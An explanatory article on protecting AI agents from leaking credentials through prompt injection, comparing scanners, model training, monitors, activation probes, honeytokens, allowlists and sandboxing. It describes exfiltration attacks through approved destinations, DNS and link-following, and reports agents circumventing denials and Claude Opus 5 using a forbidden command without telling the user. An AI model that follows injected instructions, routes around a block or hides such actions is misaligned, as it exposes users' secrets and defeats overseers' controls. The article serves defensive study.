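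Other rules cover the agent's access to secrets. One flags configuration files that expose sensitive environment variables to an MCP server, and another flags code that reads the operating system's credential store. A team could use these findings to remove a secret before any injection can reach it.

Zhang and colleagues tested the scanner on 22 samples with 42 known flaws, 12 of which involved credentials. It found 40 flaws and raised six false alarms. One of the two it missed was a credential in a Markdown document. Semgrep, a general-purpose code scanner, found 10 flaws, only one of which involved a credential, and raised no false alarms. But the scanner's developers also built the test, and 42 flaws are too few to show how well it would do on other people's code. The test also measures how well the scanner finds flaws before deployment, which is easier than judging a live request.

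### Measured precision and recall

Researchers usually judge scanners by precision, the share of alarms that point to real secrets, and recall, the share of real secrets that the scanner finds. A scanner that flags everything has perfect recall but very low precision.

Basak and colleagues ran nine scanners on 818 public code repositories that contained 15,084 labelled secrets, and five of the scanners had a precision below 7%. Since 2023, developers have updated many of these tools, and others have tested them on different material. The table gives results for the 818 repositories, the issue reports used by *IssueGuard*, 97 cases that Wang and colleagues chose from real projects, and 198 values that Gorijala collected from one organisation's web applications.

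| Test material | Scanner | Precision | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| 818 code repositories (2023) | GitHub's own scanner | 75% | 36% |
| | Gitleaks | 46% | 88% |
| | TruffleHog | 6% | 52% |
| Issue reports (2026) | Gitleaks | 49% | 90% |
| | TruffleHog | 55% | 94% |
| | IssueGuard | 92% | 93% |
| 97 cases from projects (2025) | Gitleaks | 79% | 46% |
| | git-secrets | 71% | 64% |
| | Whispers | 100% | 20% |
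| | Argus | 96% | 95% |
| 198 values from web applications (2026) | TruffleHog | 90% | 36% |
| | SecretSifter | 87% | 80% |

Gitleaks finds 90% of the secrets in one test and 46% in another. Versions and settings differ, but Mishra's further explanation is that recall depends heavily on which types of key a test includes. In a comparison of three scanners on the same made-up keys, each scanner found either all the keys of a given type or none. Mishra declined to rank the scanners because the comparison had only ten types of key and none of the differences in recall was statistically significant.

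A scanner's precision depends on how common secrets are in the material it scans. In the full test in *Rare Not Random*, Betterleaks found 10,796 of 12,374 real secrets and wrongly flagged 1,031 of 43,603 harmless strings, for a precision of 91% and a false positive rate of 2.4%. More than a fifth of the strings in that test were secrets. If only one in 1,000 were, the same error rates would give a precision of about 4%. This helps explain why Wang and colleagues found that fewer than 3.4% of 2,000 TruffleHog alarms, sampled from a very large scan of public repositories, were genuine. An agent's ordinary requests may contain even fewer secrets, and people tend to ignore a tool that is usually wrong.

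Aikido Security, which employs the developer of Betterleaks, reports in the tool's launch post that the token-based test reaches 98.6% recall, against 70.4% for entropy. To get these figures, the developer ran each filter on strings that the dataset had already labelled and measured how many real secrets it kept. The token-based filter also had better precision, at 57% against 21%. The complete scanner, which first has to find the strings, had 87% recall. The developer adjusted some rules while working with this dataset and thinks a few of its labels are wrong.

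Gorijala's test comes closest to live web traffic. SecretSifter examines what websites send to a browser, such as scripts and data, and users can also set it to scan outgoing requests. It found far more than TruffleHog, but Gorijala developed it at the organisation that supplied the test data and wrote some of its rules for that organisation's credentials. Also, 40 of the 198 values were identifiers that don't grant access by themselves. When Gorijala gave several competing scanners six extra rules suited to the data, the best of them did about as well as SecretSifter on unencrypted text. A company may therefore gain more from writing a few rules for its own keys than from switching scanners.

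### Adding context

A key in a tutorial can look exactly like one that controls a real account, so a rule that checks only the string cannot tell them apart. IssueGuard uses a small language model to classify each possible secret by the text around it, which lets it discard placeholders. This gave it nearly twice the precision of Gitleaks and TruffleHog, with about the same recall.

Argus, the system by Wang and colleagues, uses more context. TruffleHog picks out candidate strings, and agents based on GPT-4o, a 2024 model, check whether each one has the right format or contains a placeholder such as "username". If that doesn't settle the matter, the agents read the surrounding text for signs that the string is only an example. They can then search the project for files that use it. In one case, a file held a private key with no explanation, but the agents found that the project's payment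 code loaded it, and concluded that it was real.

The search through the project made the biggest difference. Argus classified 76% of the 97 cases correctly when it used only the string, 77% when it also read the surrounding text, and 95% when it also searched the project. Its recall of 95% covers only real secrets that TruffleHog had flagged, because Wang and colleagues took the cases from TruffleHog's results. The test could not count secrets that TruffleHog had overlooked, and the researchers acknowledge that the later stages cannot recover them.

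A proxy that screens an agent's requests has less information, because it receives the value and the destination but normally cannot search the project to learn what the value is for. The program that runs the agent could do that search, since it has access to the same files, but speed would still be a problem. Argus cost only about two cents per case, but it took 42 seconds, which is acceptable for reviewing an alarm and far too slow for checking every request.

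## The case for watching the instructions and the agent

A screen on outgoing traffic acts only when a secret is already in a message. By that point Nadia's agent had read a hostile forum reply, adopted its instructions and listed its environment variables. Its task was to find out why departures appeared an hour late, which did not require sending a key to an unknown site. A monitor at any of those three steps could have stopped the leak without recognising the key.

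Supporters of this approach want to detect attempts to cause a leak by examining the instructions that reach the agent or what the agent does next. Part of this work happens during the model's training, and monitors that run alongside the model do the rest.

### Training the model to refuse

If the model ignores the forum reply, nothing leaks and no alarm interrupts the user. Developers train for this by exposing a model to hidden instructions and rewarding it for completing the user's task without following them. Human testers can't produce attacks fast enough, so OpenAI built an automated attacker. *GPT-Red* (2026) describes how OpenAI trained it through self-play, in which models improve by competing with each other. OpenAI uses the attacker to train the models it releases, while trying to preserve their ability to do legitimate work.

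TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* reports that GPT-Red succeeded against GPT-5.6 Sol in about 0.05% of direct attacks, where the hostile text comes from the user, and in 3.77% of indirect ones. The indirect figure fell to 0.21% for Sol's successor, GPT-6 Astra, according to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which describes the model's safety tests. OpenAI had also used the GPT-Red approach to train Astra, so this result is better evidence about familiar attacks than about new ones.

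Outside tests help with that problem. Gray Swan, a security company, runs public competitions in which people attack AI agents, and it collects the attacks for its benchmarks. OpenAI's card reports results on one collection. Anthropic's card for Claude Opus 5 reports results on another, and Schneier on Security's *Anthropic’s Opus 5 Is Better at Resisting Prompt Injection* (2026) quotes them. Gray Swan also tests new models itself for its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* and keeps the test items private so that they stay out of training data. iAfrica's *New Independent Tracker Finds Wide Safety Gaps Between AI Models* and Fakti.bg's *Some AI Models Lie to Achieve Higher Scores* cover the tracker's results.

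| Attacks | Model | Attack success rate |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-Red, indirect, average | GPT-5.6 Sol | 3.77% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 0.21% |
| Gray Swan collection in OpenAI's card, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 27.0% |
| | GPT-6 Astra | 8.5% |
| Gray Swan collection in Anthropic's card, within 15 attempts | GPT-5.6 Sol | 20.0% |
| | Muse Spark (Meta) | 16.5% |
| | Claude Opus 4.8 | 5.5% |
| | Claude Opus 5 | 2.0% |
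| Gray Swan's tracker, within 15 attempts | Nemotron 3.5 Super VL (Nvidia) | 94.3% |
| | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot) | 64.7% |
| | Gemini 4 Argon (Google) | 2.3% |

The Gray Swan figures give the chance that at least one of 15 attempts succeeds. This matters because an attacker can plant text on many pages and needs only one success. On a single attempt, the rate for Opus 5 was 0.2%. Astra's 8.5% and Opus 5's 2.0% don't show which of the two is safer, because they come from different collections, and the same model can score differently on each. GPT-5.6 Sol scored 27.0% on one and 20.0% on the other.

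Models have clearly improved, but the choice of model still matters a lot. A company that runs an open-weight model on its own machines could have an agent that attackers nearly always trick within 15 attempts. Even the best models are sometimes tricked. PromptArmor's *FrontierBreach* claims successful attacks on leading models from every provider, and calls itself the only known benchmark to succeed against Google's Gemini 4 Carbon. Gray Swan's tracker contradicts the second claim, since it lists a 2.5% attack success rate for that model. PromptArmor also sells security services, but its finding that no model is immune agrees with Gray Swan's. iAfrica reports that Zico Kolter, Gray Swan's chief scientist, warns that attackers are adapting too, using long passages resembling code that models mistake for genuine instructions.

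The same model can also be safe in one product and weak in another. In February 2026, VentureBeat compared two results for Claude Opus 4.6. In a restricted coding environment, all 200 attacks failed. When the model operated a desktop through its graphical interface, a single attempt worked 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported that Opus 5 later had no failures in 129 browser scenarios. By a standard statistical rule, that result is still compatible with a true failure rate of up to about 2.3%, assuming future attacks resemble those in the test.

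Agents can also disclose data without any attack. OpenAI tested its models in workplace applications with ambiguous instructions, similar-looking resources and complex permissions. Sol disclosed data improperly in 14.1% of cases and Astra in 4.3%. When OpenAI gave the models a policy on when to ask the user for approval, Sol's rate fell to 8.8% but Astra's stayed about the same, at 4.5%. A monitor that looks for hostile instructions may find none in such cases.

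### Classifying text before the agent reads it

An operator who cannot retrain a model can put a classifier in front of it that checks each web page, email or file and blocks anything that looks like an injection. The classifier works with any company's model and could have removed the forum reply before Nadia's agent processed it.

The classifier has to catch many phrasings of an attack without blocking ordinary documents, which often contain instructions. In *Caught in the Act(ivation)*, Chauhan and Revankar (2026) measured an input filter that detected 60% of attacks and wrongly flagged 15% of harmless prompts. At that false positive rate, an agent that reads 20 harmless documents would trigger three false alarms on average.

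OpenAI doubts that better classifiers will solve this. Its *Designing AI agents to resist prompt injection* (March 2026) argues that the most effective attacks now resemble social engineering, the manipulation of people by deceit. Outside researchers reported one example in 2025, an email that looked like a routine follow-up about a company reorganisation and claimed that the assistant had authority to process employee records. It worked in half of OpenAI's tests with a particular user request. A classifier would have to determine that the claim of authority was false, which it can't learn from the email alone. OpenAI therefore compares the task to detecting a lie, often without the necessary context.

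In the same article, OpenAI reports that most attacks it knows of on ChatGPT fail because safety training makes the agent refuse. The two positions are compatible, even though a model that refuses a manipulative email has in some sense detected it, because the model has more information than a filter that examines only the email. It also has the user's request and the action it is about to take, so it can decline to send an employee's address to an unknown service without deciding whether the email is manipulative.

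This explanation supports judging text together with the task, but OpenAI's claim about refusals is hard to check because the company gives no count and wouldn't know about successful attacks that nobody noticed. OpenAI assumes that some manipulation will succeed, and adds a check on outgoing addresses called Safe Url.

Safeguards outside the model can greatly reduce successful attacks, according to Anthropic's figures. Anthropic tested Claude Opus 4.5 in a browser against an adaptive automated attacker that had 100 attempts in each environment. The attacks succeeded 8.0% of the time against the model alone, 7.6% with the company's old safeguards and 1.4% with improved ones. VentureBeat reports that the success rate against Opus 4.8 fell from 31.5% to 0.5% when Anthropic turned on its safeguards. These results cover each set of safeguards as a whole, so they don't show how much an input classifier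 contributes. They do suggest that OpenAI's objection applies less to a monitor built into the product, where more context is available, than to a separate filter that examines isolated text.

### A second model that judges actions

Another monitor examines what the agent proposes to do, rather than whether a page is hostile. In OpenAI's Codex, a feature called Auto-review uses a second model to assess certain commands that the agent tries to run outside its restricted area. If the model judges a command unsafe, Codex blocks it and tells the agent not to try anything similar. In Nadia's case, a reviewing model would only have to compare a question about departure times with a request that sends a key to a stranger's site.

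The block works only if the agent doesn't find another way to do the same thing. In OpenAI's test, each trial began just after a denial. At its highest reasoning setting, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around the denial in 5% of trials, mostly by retrying a similar command. In 0.3% it exploited gaps in a badly configured version of the feature. Astra made no such attempts. Anthropic found a related case while monitoring its own staff's use of Claude Opus 5. When the model could not open a website with its page-reading tool, it used a terminal command, which its instructions forbade, and did not tell the user. Anthropic saw attempts to circumvent classifiers or network restrictions in fewer than 0.01% of the completions it monitored. In all these cases, the agent was trying to finish its task and no outsider had hijacked it.

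*Cross-Layer Semantic Flow Reconstruction for Attack Detection in Agentic Systems* (Cai, Wei and colleagues, 2026) compared a judge called AlignmentCheck with the paper's own monitor, AScope. Both were tested on 645 records of agents working in banking, Slack, travel and office software while under attack through injected instructions. GPT-5.6 Sol made the final judgment for both monitors. The attack succeeded in 288 of the records, and each monitor caught 284 of these. AlignmentCheck wrongly flagged 9.8% of the other records, and AScope wrongly flagged 22.7%.

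Many of those false alarms may have been reactions to real injections that failed, because the researchers counted an attack only if it achieved its goal. The false positive rate on ordinary work, with no injection present, could be quite different. The researchers also tested only one style of attack. They gave the judge complete records, whereas a judge meant to prevent a leak has to decide partway through a task.

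### Linking events across tools

AlignmentCheck did better than AScope when both had only the agent's own records, but AScope is designed to combine those records with the operating system's. An agent's log might show that it ran a script to prepare a report, while the operating system's log shows that a process opened a credential file and connected to a numeric address.

AScope builds a graph whose nodes are agents, processes, files and network addresses. It gives each event a risk score, which rises if the event involves sensitive data, a risky operation or a destination that is not on a list of trusted ones. It then adds up the events along each path through the graph:

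Path score = Σ γ^(age of event) × risk of event

An event's age is the time between it and the end of the path, and γ is a number up to 1 that makes older events count for less. If γ were 0.9 per minute, for example, reading a file ten minutes before the last event would count for about 35% of its original risk. A supervising model reviews the highest-scoring paths and checks whether they fit the user's request, send sensitive data to an untrusted destination or give a program powers it should not have.

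Cai and colleagues built ten scenarios with both kinds of record. AScope found 55 of the 72 malicious nodes and wrongly flagged two, for a precision of 96.5% and a recall of 76.4%. When the researchers gave the same supervising model the raw logs without the graph, precision fell to 23.1% and recall to 20.8%, so most of the benefit came from connecting the events. AScope recovered only 13 of 23 whole attack paths, partly because it merged paths that met at the same node.

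AScope was tested on only ten scenarios, which its developers created themselves, and it is slow. Processing about 2,000 log entries took between 52 and 197 seconds, depending on the model. At that speed, a security team can use AScope to find out what happened and which key to replace, but not to check each request before it is sent.

### Reading the model's activations

A monitor could act sooner if it could detect, before a model writes anything, that the model is about to misuse a secret. Chauhan and Revankar tried this with activation probes. Activations are the numbers a language model computes for each token at each layer, and a probe is a small classifier that looks for a pattern in them.

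The probe has to look in the right place. In these models, the activations for a token depend only on that token and earlier ones. If a key comes before a hostile instruction in the context window, nothing about the instruction can appear in the key's activations. The researchers therefore took activations from the end of the prompt, where the model has processed both, and averaged them. They did this in the last quarter of the model's layers and compared each layer with its usual state on 500 harmless prompts:

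D = √ Σ (zⱼ − μⱼ)² / (σⱼ² + 0.001)

Here zⱼ is one number in the averaged activations, and μⱼ and σⱼ² are its mean and variance on the harmless prompts. A large D means the layer is in an unusual state. A small neural network with 9,473 parameters combines the distances from all layers into one score.

The researchers compared the probe with detectors that read the model's output. They measured each detector's AUROC, the probability that it scores a randomly chosen attack higher than a randomly chosen harmless case. A detector that guesses at random gets 0.5, and a perfect one gets 1.

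| Detector | AUROC | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|
| Substring matching | 0.73 | 0.08 |
| Approximate matching | 0.80 | 0.11 |
| Llama Guard, a safety classifier | 0.85 | 0.18 |
| Similarity of meaning | 0.90 | 0.09 |
| Activation probe | 0.998 | 0.015 |

The probe also kept working when the model encoded the secret in its answer, since it doesn't depend on the form of the output. Chauhan and Revankar knew where the credentials were in each prompt. They consider the AUROC plausible only under such controlled conditions and warn against expecting similar results in practice. The table covers only Qwen-2.5, an open model with 7 billion parameters, and the other models in the study had at most 8 billion. Nobody has tested whether a probe trained on one model works on another.

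The method also needs access to the model's internals, which customers of most commercial models do not have. A vendor has this access to its own models, so it could in principle run such a probe on them.

### Honeytokens among the real keys

As a second defence, Chauhan and Revankar placed honeytokens, which are fake keys, beside the real secrets in the context window. An exact match with a honeytoken is strong evidence of theft, because no legitimate task requires a fake key.

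A fake key is useless if an attacker can tell it from a real one. For each type of credential, the researchers counted how often each character follows another in real examples, and generated fakes with similar patterns. They added random noise to the counts so that no single real key would much affect the result. They then tested whether statistical tests and a trained classifier could distinguish the fakes from real keys.

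If an attacker picks one visible key at random, the chance of detection is

k/(m + k) × (1 − b)

where m is the number of real keys, k is the number of honeytokens and b is the share of leaked honeytokens that the detector misses. With two real keys, six fake ones and a miss rate of 5%, this gives 6/8 × 0.95, or about 71%. Raising the number of fakes to 18 increases it to about 86%. More fakes can never bring it above 95%, because the detector still misses some.

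The formula assumes a thief who takes one key and cannot tell which are real. An agent that sends out its whole environment would send every honeytoken too, and the chance of detection would be at least 95%. But Nadia's key is in a variable called `FERRY_API_KEY`, and an attacker who knows that name can ask for the variable directly and avoid every honeytoken. Chauhan and Revankar acknowledge that such clues can defeat the method, and they exclude them from their model of the attack. An operator would have to give the honeytokens equally convincing names and avoid revealing which key each tool uses.

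### A running leakage score

A secret can also leak a little at a time, in messages that each look harmless. The third defence estimates how much each of the agent's answers reveals about the secret and adds up the estimates over the conversation.

To make the estimate, a trained model judges how well the answer matches the real secret context and each of 16 decoys. If p is the share of its confidence that goes to the real one, the answer's score is log₂(17p) bits. The score is zero when the answer reveals nothing, because the model can only guess and p is 1/17. It rises to log₂ 17, or about 4.09 bits, when the answer gives the secret away completely and p is 1. The system removes suspicious text when the total reaches 90% of a chosen budget and blocks the answer when it reaches 100%.

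The researchers tested a budget of 10 bits on 50 synthetic conversations. Each had 20 turns, four to eight of which contained an attempt to extract part of a secret. The running score detected 90% of the attacks, on average at the ninth turn, and blocked no harmless answers. Llama Guard, which classified each turn separately, detected 12%, a honeytoken detector 6% and substring matching none. With only 50 conversations, the 95% confidence interval for the running score's detection rate is about 79% to 96%.

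Each answer can add at most 4.09 bits to the score, so an agent that revealed an entire key in its first answer would stay well below the budget of 10 bits. Other detectors have to catch such sudden leaks. The attacks that escaped in the test came early in the conversation and ended before the total was high enough. An attacker could also reset the score by starting a new conversation, unless the operator keeps the total across sessions. The score is an estimate, and Chauhan and Revankar do not claim that it sets a firm limit on what an agent can reveal.

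They also tested the defences on single-turn attacks from public collections, where the running score can add little.

| Defence | Attacks detected | False positive rate | Added delay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Search of the output for honeytokens | 30% | 0% | 2 ms |
| Input filter | 60% | 15% | 120 ms |
| Honeytoken search and input filter | 82% | 15% | 122 ms |
| Full prototype without the probe | 71% | 0.8% | 14 ms |
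| Activation probe alone | 88% | 1.5% | 1 ms |
| Full prototype | 94% | 1.8% | 16 ms |

A customer without access to a model's activations would therefore get the 71% version. All these results concern secrets in the agent's written answers. The study excludes credentials in structured tool-call arguments, the values an agent fills in when it asks to use a tool, and Chauhan and Revankar call this omission a severe blind spot. Nadia's agent leaked her key in such a value, the address of the page it asked to open. Chauhan and Revankar recommend checking these arguments for honeytokens and cumulative leakage before the tool runs, but they have not tested that version.

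## The case for restricting where requests can go

Nadia's agent sent her key to `collector.example`, a site unrelated to ferry bookings. Checking the hostname alone could have stopped the request. If the company had given the agent an allowlist, the list might have included the company's code host, a few documentation sites and a package registry, where developers publish software components for others to download. `collector.example` would not have been on it, so the request would have failed.

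Checking a request's destination against a list of allowed servers works the same way whatever the request contains. An agent can encode a key, encrypt it or split it across twenty messages, and a content screen may miss every version, but none of these changes puts the attacker's server on the list. Rewording the injected instructions doesn't help the attacker either, because the check never processes them.

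An allowlist also works when the harmful instruction comes from the user. Anthropic's *How we contain Claude across products*, published in May 2026, describes an internal exercise in which a researcher tricked an employee into giving Claude Code a prompt that looked like routine setup work but included a step that sent the employee's cloud credentials to an outside server. Claude sent the credentials in 24 of 25 trials. A monitor that compares the agent's actions with the user's request would have found nothing wrong, since the request included the theft. Anthropic concludes that the only protection in such a case is to limit the agent's environment, either by blocking the outbound request or by keeping the credential file out of the agent's reach.

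Willison argues that in security "99% is a failing grade", because attackers will find the remaining 1%. Of his three ingredients for data theft, he considers the way out generally the easiest to remove. Anthropic reports that attacks on Claude Opus 4.7 in a Gray Swan benchmark succeeded about 0.1% of the time on a single attempt and 5–6% of the time after 100 adaptive attempts. Repetition does not weaken an allowlist in this way, because the hundredth request to `collector.example` fails like the first unless there is a mistake in the list or in the program that enforces it.

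### Enforcing the list outside the model

Telling the agent to visit only approved sites would offer little protection, since a prompt injection could override the instruction. A separate program has to enforce the restriction.

Claude Code originally required users to approve each file change, terminal command and network request. According to Anthropic, they approved about 93% of these prompts. Most of the actions were probably harmless, so the rate alone doesn't show carelessness, but Anthropic also found that users paid less attention as the number of prompts grew. It therefore added a sandbox, a restricted area for running programs, built on existing security tools for macOS and Linux. The sandboxed agent can read files and change those in its project folder, but it has no network access by default. It could still read Nadia's `.env` file, but it couldn't send the contents anywhere.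 The sandbox reduced the number of prompts by 84%, because users no longer had to approve actions that it made safe.

When a user approves some hosts, a proxy on the same computer enforces the list. According to SecurityWeek, all of the sandbox's outbound traffic passes through this proxy, which blocks connections to any other host. Nothing the model writes can change the list, as long as it is stored where the agent cannot edit it.

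The restriction has to cover DNS lookups as well as web requests. The Hacker News (2026) reported that ChatGPT's environment for running code blocked direct outbound requests but let data out through DNS lookups until OpenAI fixed the flaw on 20 February 2026. It found no evidence that anyone had exploited the flaw.

The program that enforces the restrictions can also have faults. SecurityWeek describes two in Claude Code's sandbox, both since fixed. One caused a setting that should have blocked all traffic to allow all of it, and the other involved malformed host names. Anthropic says that in its own failures, widely used isolation tools held up while the custom code around them broke. A team that builds its own proxy should therefore test it at least as carefully as the rest of the system.

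A sandbox controls only the programs inside it, so chat windows that load images and services that build link previews need their own restrictions.

### OpenAI's exact-address check

OpenAI considered a list of trusted sites for ChatGPT and decided it would not be enough. One problem is that many legitimate sites can redirect visitors to other addresses, so an attacker can sometimes use a link to a trusted site to bring the agent to a hostile one. This defeats a check that examines only the original link, but a proxy that checks every new connection would still block the second site if it was not on the list.

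OpenAI's other objection is harder to answer. People visit far more sites than any short list can hold, so a strict list would often warn users about harmless pages, and they would learn to click through the warnings. Anthropic's experience with approval prompts supports this concern.

In January 2026, OpenAI described an alternative that checks the exact address instead of the site. A program called a crawler explores the public web as a search engine does and records the addresses it finds. It has no access to users' conversations, accounts or personal data. ChatGPT loads a page or image automatically only if its address is in the crawler's records. Otherwise, the system tells the agent to try a different site or warns the user that the link is unverified and may contain information from the conversation.

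This would have stopped the leak from Nadia's agent if her product had used it. The crawler may well have recorded the forum thread, so the agent could have opened it and read the hostile reply. But the address containing `FAKE-FERRY-0417` would not be in the records, because nobody who knew the key had published it. The crawler might also have recorded the front page of `collector.example`. If the agent had loaded that page, the stranger would have learned that an agent had followed the instructions, but would not have learned the key.

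The check limits how much information an address can carry, but an agent can still leak some through its choice of which known page to visit. If an attacker controls N pages that the crawler has recorded, one visit can convey at most log₂ N bits. With 1,000 pages, that is about 10 bits, so leaking a random 128-bit key would take at least 13 visits, whereas a single address that the agent composes freely can hold the whole key.

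OpenAI acknowledges this remaining leak in a technical paper, *Preventing URL-Based Data Exfiltration in Language-Model Agents*. Rehberger, who had reported the original problem in ChatGPT in early 2023, reviewed the paper in Embrace The Red's *OpenAI Explains URL-Based Data Exfiltration Mitigations in New Paper*. He calls the check a significant improvement and suggests two ways to reduce the leak further. The system could keep a copy of each page for a few minutes, so repeat visits would not reach the site, or it could forbid the agent to open the same address twice in a session. He expects either measure to make theft harder but not to prevent it entirely. He had not tested whether OpenAI already used them.

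He is also concerned that the check won't be applied everywhere. OpenAI introduced an earlier version in December 2023, but Embrace The Red reports that parts of OpenAI's macOS and iOS apps lacked it. A new feature can reopen the leak if its developers don't know to apply the check.

Anthropic's page-fetching tool for Claude also limits which addresses it can open, and a flaw in it shows why the source of an approved address matters. The tool could open addresses that the user had typed or a web search had returned, as well as links on pages it had already fetched. In July 2026, Willison described how the researcher Ayush Paul exploited the tool's ability to follow links. His site offered the agent a series of links, and the agent's choices revealed the user's name, home city and employer. Anthropic, which said it had already found the problem itself, stopped the tool from following links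 on fetched pages. OpenAI's check is stricter on this point because a link that a hostile site generates during a visit will not be in the crawler's records.

OpenAI promises only that its check will prevent an agent from quietly leaking a user's data through the URLs it fetches. The check does not guarantee that a page is truthful or free of hostile instructions, or stop a site from manipulating the user. An agent could also leak a secret in the body of a message, such as a public comment, and preventing that requires a different control.

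### Asking the user to confirm

OpenAI calls this safeguard Safe Url. When it detects that a request would send a third party something the assistant learned in the conversation, it can block the request and have the agent try another way, or show the user the information and ask for confirmation. According to OpenAI, the safeguard also covers page visits and bookmarks in its Atlas browser, and searches and page visits in Deep Research, which compiles reports from many sources. Small apps that users create in ChatGPT run in a sandbox that asks for consent to unexpected communications.

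OpenAI compares the agent to a customer-service worker who can issue refunds. The employer knows some customers will lie, so it limits how much the worker can give away instead of relying on the worker to spot every lie. Safe Url applies the same reasoning to the agent.

Confirmation works best when warnings are rare and users can understand them. Nadia would probably recognise her own key in an address and refuse, but if the agent had encoded the key, the address might look like any other long link. Relying on her to confirm requests effectively makes her a content screen, which can miss altered secrets. An allowlist avoids that weakness.

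Many users have less expertise than Nadia. Anthropic accepts that office workers can't be expected to judge terminal commands, and recommends that administrators set fixed limits for those workers. Even among developers, Anthropic found that experienced users approved actions automatically about twice as often as new users, though they also interrupted the agent more often.

### When an approved destination receives the stolen data

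An allowlist fails if the attacker can receive data through a site on it. This happened with Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for office work. Cowork ran its code in a virtual machine (a simulated computer isolated from the user's own) that could contact very few sites. One was Anthropic's application programming interface (API), the service through which programs use Claude, which Cowork needed in order to work.

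Two days after Anthropic released a preview of Cowork in January 2026, PromptArmor published *Claude Cowork Exfiltrates Files*. In its test, a user gave the agent access to a folder of confidential property documents and uploaded a file with hidden instructions. The agent followed them and sent one of the documents to Anthropic's file-storage service using the attacker's key, so the document arrived in the attacker's Anthropic account. The proxy allowed the request because the service was on the list of allowed destinations, and nobody had to approve it. This test used Claude Haiku, a smaller model. In another scenario, PromptArmor got the more resistant Claude Opus 4.5 to leak customer records the same way.

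Rehberger had found the flaw months earlier in Claude's environment for running code. Embrace The Red's *Claude Pirate* describes how the default network setting, "Package managers only", also allowed access to Anthropic's API. Rehberger reported the flaw on 25 October 2025. Anthropic closed his report within an hour as out of scope, but said five days later that this had been a mistake. He proposed that the sandbox let Claude communicate only with the logged-in user's account.

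Anthropic's eventual fix for Cowork works similarly. A proxy inside the virtual machine now inspects requests to the API and passes only those that carry the session's access token, so it rejects requests that use an attacker's key. It also blocks headers that could make a server fetch data from elsewhere. Anthropic put the proxy inside the virtual machine because its servers could not tell whether a request came from Cowork or another customer's program.

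The company now treats each allowlist entry as a "capability grant" that gives the agent access to everything the site can do, including storing files for strangers. Cases collected by Willison show that attackers can choose from more than one kind of site.

| Product | Approved destination | Why it could receive stolen data | Response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Cowork | Anthropic's API | It accepted uploads to any customer's account | A proxy now accepts only the session's own token |
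| Superhuman, an email app | A Google domain approved for images | The domain also hosts forms that save submitted data | Superhuman issued a fix |
| Antigravity, Google's code editor | A public service that logs web requests | Anyone could create a log there and read it | In November 2025, Google listed data theft as a known issue and was working on fixes |
| Agentforce, Salesforce's agent platform | A domain whose registration had expired | Researchers registered it and received the data | Salesforce corrected its list and restricted the agent's links |

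Removing the expired domain and the logging service would have inconvenienced users little. The other two cases are harder, because users needed the approved sites for legitimate work. Judging by the Cowork fix, a safe rule for such a site has to check the account as well as the host. The proxy must then read part of each request, but it doesn't need to recognise the secret, so encoding the stolen file would not help an attacker.

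Anthropic could build this rule because it controlled both the agent and the service. For a code-hosting site, the ferry company would need a proxy that can tell the company's repositories from a stranger's, and the proxy would have to make similar distinctions for every other site on the company's list. Logs are a poor substitute because, as Anthropic notes, such a theft looks like a successful, authorised API call.

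### Which tasks can use a short list

An allowlist suits a build job, which turns source code into a finished program. The job downloads the same components from the same few registries each time, so engineers can write the list in advance. A request to any other destination probably means a mistake or an attack. Engineers can reduce the remaining risk by having the job download from the company's own copy of a registry, where outsiders have no accounts.

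OpenAI's *Introducing Lockdown Mode and Elevated Risk labels in ChatGPT* (2026) shows a Codex settings screen with a list of permitted domains and a separate choice of permitted request types. Allowing only requests that fetch data stops an agent from posting a file, but the agent can still put secrets in the web address it requests. In the Superhuman case, the Google form saved data contained in the address of an ordinary fetch request.

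Allowed sites are harder to list in advance for open web research, because the useful site is often one that nobody knew about. Nadia's agent had to search for an unfamiliar error, and a list of three documentation sites might have kept it from finding the answer. OpenAI's exact-address check leaves much more of the web open, but it can still interrupt the agent when it needs a page that is new or that the crawler has missed.

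Lockdown Mode, an optional ChatGPT setting, limits requests more strictly but removes or restricts some features. OpenAI introduced it for organisations in February 2026 and began extending it to personal accounts in June. Browsing uses only stored copies of pages, so no live requests leave OpenAI's network, according to OpenAI. The agent can still read a stored hostile page, but it cannot contact the attacker's site by browsing. OpenAI's *Lockdown Mode* warns that search results may be missing or out of date. The setting also turns off Deep Research, the agent mode and file downloads for data analysis, and limits the display of images. OpenAI considers it unnecessary for most users.

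Even then, OpenAI does not guarantee that data cannot leak. Organisations can keep connected apps available in Lockdown Mode, and an app that can write somewhere widely visible can leak data just as a badly chosen allowlist entry can. OpenAI therefore advises administrators to enable such actions only if they are sure that an attacker cannot see the result. Lockdown Mode also does not affect network access in Codex, so developers who use both must restrict Codex separately.

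## The case for keeping secrets away from untrusted text

Nadia's agent found the wrong time zone without using the key `FAKE-FERRY-0417`, which it had only because it inherited her terminal's environment variables. Without that variable, the agent would have had no key to send, even if it had followed every instruction in the forum reply.

Supporters of this approach want to remove an agent's access to private data, the first of Willison's three ingredients for theft, or at least keep that data apart from text that strangers can write. An agent can't leak a secret it can't reach, however the attacker words the injection and wherever the request goes. The simplest measures take minutes, while the most thorough require redesigning the agent.

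### Cleaning the environment

An operator can start the agent, and every command it runs, with only the environment variables they need. Listing the variables to keep is safer than listing the ones to remove, because it also excludes variables that nobody thought about. For example, a list that keeps only `PATH` and `HOME` leaves out `DATABASE_URL`, which the Codex name filter misses.

GitHub does something similar in Agentic Workflows, which runs coding agents automatically on a project through GitHub Actions, a service for automated jobs. According to GitHub's *Under the hood* (2026), tokens and keys in Actions are in environment variables and configuration files that every process on the virtual machine can see. GitHub wanted its agents to have "zero access to secrets", so it put each agent in its own container. GitHub's *Security Architecture* describes a mode that passes only some of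 the machine's variables, such as `USER` and `PATH`, into the container.

Secrets in files need separate protection. GitHub warns that a hijacked agent with a terminal could search configuration files, workflow logs and the keys that developers use to log in to other machines. GitHub can't hide the whole disk, because coding agents need compilers and other programs stored there. Instead, it gives the agent a read-only view of the machine's files and covers selected paths with empty directories. The home directory stays readable and writable in this mode, so a credential file there would be exposed unless one of the empty directories covers it.

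### Tokens that do little and expire soon

If a task requires a credential, the operator can issue one that has few permissions and expires soon. Suppose the booking service offered a token that expired after an hour and could only be used to read timetables. Someone who stole it could see departure times, which are public anyway, but could not change a booking.

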